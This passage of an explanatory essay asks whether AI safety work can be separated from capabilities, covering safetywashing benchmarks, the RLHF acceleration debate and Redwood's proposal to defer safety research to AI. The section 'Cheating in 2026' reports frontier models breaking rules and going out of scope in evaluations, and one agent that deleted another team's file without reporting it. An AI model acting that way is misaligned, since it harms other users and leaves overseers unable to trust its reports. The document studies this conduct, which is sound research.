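where $z_{ij}$ is its standardised result on test $j$ and $w_j$ is the weight of that test. This single number accounted for 70.8% of the variation in the results, so a model that did well on one test mostly did well on the others.

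The team then ranked the models by capabilities and by each safety benchmark, and calculated the Spearman correlation between the two rankings. A correlation of 100% means the rankings are identical, −100% means one is the reverse of the other, and a value near zero means they are mostly unrelated.

On some of the original benchmarks, such as the rate of successful attacks or a test of knowledge useful for making weapons, a higher score meant a less safe model. The team reversed these measures so that higher always meant safer. Otherwise, a dangerous skill that grew with capability would have shown the same strong positive correlation with capability as a safety property that grew with it.

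| Benchmark | What a higher score means | Correlation with capabilities |
|---|---|---|
| ETHICS | Recognises everyday moral considerations | 82.2% |
| TruthfulQA | Avoids common misconceptions | 81.2% |
| MT-Bench | Gives answers that people would prefer | 78.7% |
| Three jailbreak tests | Resists prompts meant to defeat its safeguards | −28.4% to −42.8% |
| Sycophancy | Does not just repeat the answer the user favours | −66.8% |
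| WMDP | Lacks knowledge useful for biological, chemical or cyber attacks | −81.1% to −87.5% |

For comparison, the ordinary capabilities tests correlated with one another at 67.5% on average, so ETHICS, TruthfulQA and MT-Bench look much like capabilities tests. This makes sense for TruthfulQA because a model with more knowledge will repeat fewer myths. ETHICS tests whether a model can recognise a moral problem, which is different from acting well. The correlation with capabilities was −49.9% for MACHIAVELLI, a set of text adventure games that measures how far an agent seeks power and does harm.

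WMDP has the most strongly negative results, but they are the least surprising, because a model that learns more chemistry will learn more about dangerous chemistry. Sycophancy is better evidence against the idea that capability brings safety, because the more capable models in this sample were usually worse at telling users they were wrong, even though greater capability could have made them better at it.

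The way researchers score a property can matter as much as the property itself. A model is well calibrated if it is right 70% of the time when it says it is 70% sure. Researchers often use the Brier score, where lower is better. If a model always states confidence $c$ and is right with frequency $p$, its score in the simplest case is

$$(p-c)^2 + p(1-p).$$

The first term measures calibration, and the second shrinks as a model that is usually right becomes more accurate. A hypothetical model that is right 60% of the time and gives 60% confidence is perfectly calibrated and has a Brier score of 0.24. Another that is right 95% of the time but gives only 85% confidence is off by ten points, yet it scores 0.0575, which looks much better because lower scores are better. Across the real chat models, the Brier score correlated 95.5% with accuracy on a broad knowledge test, while a measure of calibration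 alone correlated only 20.1%. A company could therefore report a better Brier score as progress in honesty about uncertainty when its model had only learned more facts.

Ren and colleagues call this kind of misrepresentation *safetywashing*, and say it need not be deliberate. One of their examples is a set of questions about social bias that comes in two versions. In the ambiguous version, the text does not contain the answer, so a model that picks one may be relying on a stereotype. In the other version, which the creators of the questions included for contrast, the text does contain the answer. Google DeepMind reported scores on this second version as a safety result, even though they correlated 76.8% with capabilities.

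### What finding half the benchmarks entangled means

Ren and colleagues concluded that around half of the safety benchmarks largely track general capabilities. This partly supports LeCun, since a laboratory that never thought about TruthfulQA would still have improved its score by building better models. They advise safety researchers to leave such problems to scale and work on those that will remain. That advice assumes some problems will remain, and the results for sycophancy and jailbreaks suggest they will. Higher scores on the benchmarks that track capabilities also don't mean that total risk has fallen, because the same growth in capability made the models more knowledgeable about weapons.

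"Half" is a share of the benchmarks the team chose, so it doesn't mean that half of AI safety comes automatically with more capable models. The study left out areas without well-established benchmarks, including transparency and anomaly detection, which was the main example in 2022.

A more serious limit is that a correlation across models does not show what a research project causes. If the companies with the largest models also do the most safety training, safety and capability will rise together across the sample even if capability contributes nothing to safety. Ren and colleagues make a similar point when they say that a widely adopted safety technique could itself make a benchmark correlate with scale. A negative correlation can mislead in the same way, for instance if larger models have had more training in pleasing users. Their sycophancy results are a partial check on this, because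 base models, which have not had chat training, showed almost the same correlation (−65.6%).

Rank correlations also don't show the size of an effect. If the least capable model scored 90 for safety, the most capable scored 91 and the rest fell in order between them, the correlation would be 100%, even though greater capability had barely improved safety.

A direct test would apply one method to one model and measure safety and capability before and after, as Hendrycks and Mazeika recommended. Ren and colleagues doubt that researchers will keep to such a rule, because they have dropped similar rules before. They prefer benchmarks designed to remove the influence of capability, as the pure calibration measure does. A well-designed benchmark keeps companies from presenting a bigger model as a safer one, but only a before-and-after comparison shows how a particular project changed safety and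 capability.

### Cheating in 2026

*Cheating behaviour in frontier model evaluations* (2026), from the UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), describes tests in which models had to find a hidden string of characters by hacking a simulated system. AISI counted a run as cheating if the model broke an explicit rule or went outside the task's scope to take a shortcut. Every model cheated some of the time, and AISI found no clear sign that more capable models cheated more or less often.

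The Next Web's *Every frontier AI model the UK tested for cheating cheated* reports cheating rates from 475 runs per model. OpenAI's GPT-5.4 cheated in 14.1% of runs, GPT-5.5 in 11.4% and GPT-5.6 Sol in 12.6%, differences small enough to be chance. Anthropic's Opus 4.7 cheated in 9.1%. AISI infers that training methods, including alignment training, substantially affect this behaviour. This is plausible, but AISI compared finished models and did not vary their training. AISI also warns that a constant rate of cheating becomes more dangerous as models grow more capable, because they may find shortcuts that do more damage and are harder to detect.

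In December 2026, the security start-up Gray Swan published a broader comparison, the *Frontier Hazard Tracker*, which reports how often agents cheat on ordinary tasks, averaged over 25 scenarios. *OpenAI and Anthropic Agents Cheat Far Less Than Rivals* (Faisal, 2026) describes one case in which an agent had to free up space in shared file storage. The agent deleted a 9,100-megabyte file that another team was using and finished without reporting the deletion.

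OpenAI's GPT-6.2 Astra cheated in 0.8% of runs and Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.2 in 4.1%. In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (2026), Epoch AI, a research group that merges many benchmarks into one index, found the two models about equally capable. Like Anthropic's comparison of Mythos 5 with a research model of similar ability, this suggests that something other than general capability affects how models behave.

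However, the gap may be due to chance. According to Faisal, Gray Swan ran each variant of a scenario five times, which implies at least 125 runs per model. If each model had only 125 runs, the difference would be about one cheating run against five, which chance could easily produce. The full ranking also supports LeCun's critics less than the comparison at the top does. OpenAI and Anthropic, which make the most capable models, took the seven best places, while Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash cheated in 62.8% of runs. Better engineering in general and more safety training at those two companies might each explain part of that pattern.

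LeCun could also say that an agent that deletes another team's files is not working properly, so stopping it is part of making the product work. Most customers would agree. But if "working properly" includes never cheating, his claim that safety is part of making the machine work is true by definition, and it no longer implies that developers who pursue general capabilities will get safety as well. Two models can score the same on a capabilities index while one cheats five times as often as the other, so a developer has to measure cheating separately to know whether its own model cheats.

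## Whether safety work can avoid speeding up capabilities

A project can raise a model's safety score, leave its capabilities score unchanged and still bring more powerful AI closer. If it makes a model pleasant and dependable enough to sell, the developer gets more revenue and investment, which pays for a larger model. Many people who raise this objection take AI risk seriously. Their main example is RLHF, which trains a model on human ratings and which LeCun hopes to replace.

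### How RLHF became a product

RLHF starts with a language model that has learned to continue text. People compare pairs of its answers to the same prompt and choose the better one. Developers train a second model, the reward model, to predict those choices. It gives each answer a score $r$, and the predicted probability that a person prefers answer $a$ to answer $b$ is

$$P(a \text{ preferred to } b) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(r_a-r_b)}}.$$

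If the reward model scores one answer a point higher than another, the predicted chance that a person will prefer it is 73%. Developers then train the language model to write answers that score highly. They usually penalize it for drifting far from the original model, which makes the reward model's mistakes harder to exploit.

Safety researchers liked reinforcement learning from human feedback (RLHF) because people can often recognise good behaviour even though nobody can write a formula for it. In 2017 researchers at OpenAI and DeepMind used about 900 human judgements to teach a simulated robot to do a backflip, without defining a backflip. In *Thoughts on the Impact of RLHF Research* (2023), Paul Christiano says he worked on RLHF at OpenAI because he thought researchers had to build the basic version before they could test improvements, such as having AI systems debate each other in front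 of a human judge. He expected the basic version to fail once people could no longer judge an AI's work.

The basic version of RLHF proved very valuable commercially. In 2022 OpenAI reported that people preferred the answers of a model trained this way to those of the original GPT-3, which was more than a hundred times larger. ChatGPT, also trained with RLHF, came out in November 2022 and had an estimated 100 million monthly users by January. *Safeguarding the safeguards* (Guest, Aird and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2023) cites a report that Google declared a "code red" in response. However, RLHF had little effect on test scores. GPT-4 averaged 73.7% on a set of exams before this training and 74.0% after it.

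It is unclear how much of this success RLHF explains. In the comments on *Thoughts on the impact of RLHF research*, readers compared two earlier OpenAI models, one trained to imitate the answers that people rated highest and the other trained against a reward model. Christiano said that the second was only modestly better, and that ChatGPT took off because it was easy to use and the public had not noticed how good language models already were. A critic pointed to Microsoft's Bing chatbot, Sydney, which had apparently not been trained with RLHF and behaved so badly that the critic thought it commercially hopeless. Someone else replied that Microsoft had just trained it poorly. These comparisons don't isolate the effect of RLHF, because the models may also have differed in their training data.

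### Christiano's defence and the rebuttal

Christiano argues that companies would have adopted RLHF anyway once it mattered to their profits. Safety researchers are a small part of the field and are not trying to speed it up, so he expects them to account for only a small part of its progress. He also warns of an "overhang", in which models have abilities that people have not yet noticed. Avoiding RLHF would slow progress at first, but investment would rise more abruptly once people realised what the models could do. His wild guess is that his work on RLHF and early language models sped up AI by a few tenths of a percent and brought powerful AI forward by a few days.

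If companies would have developed RLHF soon afterwards, as the first argument holds, then Christiano's team also brought forward its safety benefits only slightly, and deserves less credit for them. Christiano accepts that the timing affects both the harms and the benefits, and says that the two then have to be compared.

Christiano and the critic tried to compare them. The critic thought that ChatGPT had added about $10 billion to AI investment, mostly because of RLHF. Christiano found this unreasonable until he learned that the critic put total investment at $200 billion to $500 billion a year, which made the increase 2% to 5%. He then guessed that ChatGPT's release had brought advanced AI forward by one to four weeks. The critic guessed eight to sixteen weeks, expecting more of the new money to go directly into general AI. Both guesses cover the effect of the whole product launch, only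 part of which can be attributed to RLHF.

*Don't accelerate problems you're trying to solve* directly rebuts Christiano, disputing the assumption that somebody else would soon have made the same discovery. For example, a small group around the text game AI Dungeon knew for years that asking a model to write out its reasoning improved its answers, and laboratories began training models to do it only after the trick became public. On this view, removing an overhang is just another way of advancing capabilities. The rebuttal also sets a high standard of proof for anyone who wants to advance capabilities in the name of safety, because they already stand to gain money and prestige by finding reasons to do so.

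Its weakest argument is that a small push early in exponential growth makes catastrophe arrive much sooner. A commenter pointed out that this doesn't follow. Suppose that capabilities $C$ double every year and become dangerous at some fixed level. A discovery that multiplies $C$ by $1+\varepsilon$ brings that date forward by

$$\log_2(1+\varepsilon) \text{ years},$$

whether it comes early or late. For a gain of 1%, that is about five days. The absolute gap in capabilities keeps widening, but the date does not move any further.

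The critics would be right if growth were faster than exponential, which could happen if AI systems do more and more AI research. For example, if $dC/dt = kC^2$, the time left before capabilities become unlimited is $1/(kC)$. A 1% gain removes about 1% of that time, or 36 days if ten years remain and less than four days if one year remains. Guest and colleagues note that useful AI systems already help build their successors, so this possibility is worth taking seriously, though nobody has shown that growth follows this curve.

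### What counts as a capability

Hendrycks, who had proposed measuring the balance between safety and capabilities, debated the issue with Christiano in comments on LessWrong. Christiano had written that refusing to do any safety work that also improves capabilities would mean giving up realistic approaches to safety in exchange for small delays. Hendrycks replied that plenty of safety work has no such side effect, including transparency, anomaly detection, honesty and most research on adversarial robustness, which makes models harder to fool with deliberately crafted inputs.

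Christiano disagreed, especially about robustness and honesty. He argued that companies hesitate to use AI that is unreliable or confidently states falsehoods, so any method that fixes these faults in practice makes AI products more valuable. Hendrycks answered that commercial value differs from general capability. Making a model robust to adversarial inputs tends to lower its accuracy on ordinary images, so a researcher who wanted a smarter image classifier would not work on robustness. He also separated honesty, which he counts as a safety property, from truthfulness, which partly depends on accuracy and therefore on capability.

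Hendrycks and Christiano were using "capability" in different senses. Hendrycks meant general capabilities, while Christiano was asking what makes people buy and fund AI. General capabilities are easier to measure, but money also speeds up AI, so a project may speed up AI even if it doesn't raise scores on a capabilities test.

Hendrycks's example shows how hard it is to separate safety work from capabilities work. He blamed an OpenAI alignment team's work on RLHF for making ChatGPT arrive far earlier and sending billions of dollars into AI. This effect is mainly commercial, and GPT-4's exam scores would not have revealed it. His list of general capabilities includes helpfulness and following clear instructions, so his definition would count RLHF as capabilities work, but those qualities are also much of what customers pay for.

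His claim that most of these side effects are small was better supported. He could not name a leading model that had become more accurate because of interpretability, the study of how a model works internally. There is at least one partial exception. Poli and colleagues, cited by Guest and colleagues, wrote that their method for letting models handle longer texts would not have been possible without inspiration from interpretability research.

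Hendrycks wanted researchers to aim for minimal side effects as a working rule, because competition and wishful thinking make people bad at judging exceptions. Christiano preferred to weigh each case, and said he would choose ten units of safety with one unit of capability over one unit of safety with none. Christiano's approach is better if people can estimate those units honestly, but Hendrycks doubts they can.

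### The A, B, C estimate

Another LessWrong comment supplies a way to do the weighing. It uses three quantities:

- $A$ is the number of researchers working on existential safety (preventing AI from destroying humanity or permanently ruining its future) as a share of all AI researchers. The comment suggests 1% to 10%.
- $B$ is how much safety researchers speed up capabilities when they ignore side effects, compared with how much they would if they worked on capabilities directly. The guess is 10%.
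- $C$ is how much harm one month of faster capabilities progress does, compared with the good done by one month of faster safety progress. The guess is 10.

Suppose there are 10,000 AI researchers, of whom 1,000 work on safety, so $A$ is 10%. In a year, one safety researcher contributes a thousandth of the year's safety progress. The same person also contributes a ten-thousandth of a year's capabilities progress, multiplied by $B$. Counting each unit of capabilities progress as $C$ times as important gives

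$$\frac{\text{harm from faster capabilities}}{\text{benefit from safety}} = \frac{C \times B/10{,}000}{1/1{,}000} = A \times B \times C.$$

By the comment's guesses, the harm is 1% to 10% of the benefit. If that is right, safety researchers should prefer projects with fewer side effects when the choice is otherwise close, but should not give up a much better project to avoid side effects.

| $A$ | $B$ | $C$ | Harm as a share of benefit |
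|---|---|---|---|
| 1% | 10% | 10 | 1% |
| 10% | 10% | 10 | 10% |
| 10% | 100% | 10 | 100% |
| 1% | 1,000% | 10 | 100% |
| 10% | 1,000% | 10 | 1,000% |

According to the comment, people disagree mainly about $B$. Some people in the safety community seem to put it at 100%, or even ten times that for good alignment work. If $A$ is 10% and $C$ is 10, a $B$ of 100% cancels the whole benefit. The comment also gives reasons to think the harm is lower than the table suggests. For example, AI progress comes from faster chips and experience with products as well as from research.

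An average value of $B$ can also hide a few projects with very large side effects. In a footnote to his essay, Christiano guessed that he had been among the 100 people who did most to accelerate AI between 2017 and 2020. If so, he sped it up far more than a typical capabilities researcher, although the guess covers his work on training language models as well as RLHF. A safety team that expects its method to become standard in every product should not assume $B$ is 10%.

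The calculation assumes that safety research improves safety. A project that doesn't improve safety isn't worth doing, so its side effects are a secondary problem.

### Nielsen and LeCun

Nielsen shares LeCun's doubt that safety can be separated from capabilities, but he thinks AI could destroy humanity. In *Notes on Existential Risk from Artificial Superintelligence*, Nielsen (2023) calls the division a "false dichotomy" and says most concrete alignment work is capabilities work. He thinks the press would have largely ignored ChatGPT if it had behaved like Tay, a 2016 Microsoft chatbot that users quickly taught to post racist messages. He compares alignment techniques to the systems that control when a nuclear bomb goes off, since nobody would build bombs that exploded at random. He was still torn about whether to oppose such work, because researchers learn more from real systems than from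 abstract argument.

Nielsen's 2024 notes extend the doubt to classifying whole technologies as protective or dangerous. He imagines an army that vaccinates its own side before spreading a disease. Bostrom advises against some forms of geoengineering, while others see it as protection against climate change. Funders already give out money based on such classifications, so Nielsen wants independent people to keep re-examining them.

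By 2025 Nielsen was more worried about alignment itself. In *ASI existential risk* (2025), he argues that the underlying danger is the power superintelligence would confer, whether or not humans stay in control of it. Even if one AI refuses to design a deadly virus, someone can build or modify another that agrees. He cites the biologist Kevin Esvelt, who found that a few hundred dollars of extra training made an openly available model far more helpful to someone trying to make a pandemic agent. Alignment also makes AI more attractive to customers and governments. Nielsen believes that many alignment researchers at OpenAI and Anthropic have made extinction, or something similarly bad, more likely, though he says he desperately hopes he is wrong.

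LeCun and Nielsen agree that a company has to make its AI controllable to sell it. LeCun expects this commercial pressure to make AI safe. Nielsen expects it to produce well-behaved products, but also to spread the knowledge and money that other people will use to build dangerous systems. The turbojet comparison suits accidents better than this kind of misuse, because a sound aircraft keeps its passengers safe, while Nielsen worries that a few dangerous AI systems could do harm even if nearly all the others are sound.

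His argument depends on AI helping people find some cheap, easily made means of mass destruction, and on defences arriving too late. He concedes that fixing problems as they arise has worked for thousands of earlier inventions. If it works for AI too, making AI more useful is much less dangerous than he fears. Even if most alignment work is capabilities work, as he claims, some projects may speed up AI less than others, and he distinguishes work that makes AI companies more powerful from work that strengthens governance and defences elsewhere.

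Guest and colleagues take a less drastic view of the same incentives. They argue that companies already have good reason to pay for alignment that makes their products useful, so governments and foundations should favour work that reduces large-scale risks the most relative to how much it increases usefulness. Their examples include detecting anomalous behaviour and deliberately creating misaligned models to study them. This approach does not require a clean division between safety and capabilities.

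### How safety work could backfire

Safety work can also do harm by reassuring people too much. If a model behaves well in public, its developer may skip tests and regulators may relax. Critics raise this concern about RLHF because it can teach a model to give wrong answers that look good to a rater. Christiano replies that developers would otherwise hide the same faults with cruder fixes, and that researchers can still study models trained without RLHF. Guest and colleagues recommend outside audits, clear statements about whether a method will still work on more capable systems, and keeping the ability to withdraw a model after release.

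They also describe a "dangerous valley", which can arise even when everyone judges the risk correctly. Suppose that releasing a model is worth 10 to its developer and 20 to society, but in a disaster society would lose 200 and the developer only 20. The developer will release the model if the chance of disaster is below 50%, while society benefits on average only if it is below 10%. If safety work cuts the chance from 60% to 30%, the developer will release the model, and society's expected result will fall from zero to −40. Cutting the chance to 5% would make the result +10. A regulator that could block the release at 30% would solve the problem without discouraging the research.

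In *AI Safety*, Cappelen, Dever and Hawthorne present a more general argument that safety measures can make things worse. They imagine a rock climber who is certain to fall and who, four feet above the ground, asks a friend for chalk. The chalk would improve her grip, so she would climb higher and fall further, and the friend should refuse. Likewise, if AI is certain to fail badly at some point, and failures get worse as AI becomes more powerful, a measure that only postpones the first failure makes that failure worse.

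The philosophers offer this as a puzzle and consider several replies. One is that safety might improve faster than the danger grows, so the climber never falls. They doubt this, because fallible people have to implement every safeguard and near-perfect reliability is very hard to achieve. Another is that developers might limit the damage, as a net would for the climber, but the philosophers expect such measures to meet the same obstacles.

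A better reply is that the severity of the first failure is the wrong thing to measure. In one example from Cappelen and colleagues, a terrorist plans to blow up a village of 2,000 people, then a town of 30,000 and then a city of 400,000. Saving the village makes the first attack fifteen times as deadly, but it still saves 2,000 lives. They accept this when the later attacks are certain, but say the calculation becomes delicate when an early disaster might prevent a later one. Their argument is strongest against a patch that hides a fault until the system is more powerful, and much weaker against safety work that finds the fault or gives people time to fix it.

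### Speeding up some capabilities on purpose

Some safety researchers want to accelerate certain capabilities. Redwood Research's *How do we (more) safely defer to AIs?* starts from the expectation that people will eventually hand most safety research over to AI systems. The handover would be safest when those systems are only just good enough for the work, because more capable ones are harder to align and better at taking power. The aim is therefore to make AI good at safety research earlier, relative to more dangerous abilities. The AI would need to be good at working on messy conceptual problems, foreseeing hazards and making strategic decisions where feedback is poor.

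This is differential development applied to capabilities themselves. A Redwood Research post accepts that some general acceleration might be unavoidable. It tentatively estimates that AI systems with a good start and about a month's lead over rivals would have a better than 90% chance of managing the risks. That estimate assumes that the systems are well aligned and not secretly working against their developers, and the post says a rushed handover would still pose huge risks.

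One objection is that the same skills would help to build more powerful AI. Capabilities researchers also have to choose between vague ideas and judge work that can't be checked against known answers. Having models write out their reasoning, for example, looked like a modest idea at first but helped lead to a new generation of models. Deliberately improving such skills raises $B$ in the earlier estimate, so the project has to bring an unusually large gain in safety to compensate.

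A lack of skill may also not be what keeps AI from doing trustworthy safety research. Models that flatter users or break their instructions would be poor choices however well they reasoned, and ordinary progress may improve their reasoning anyway. If so, it makes sense to work on honesty first. The case for deliberate acceleration would be much stronger if researchers could train a model to be better at philosophy or at foreseeing hazards without making it equally better at designing its successor.
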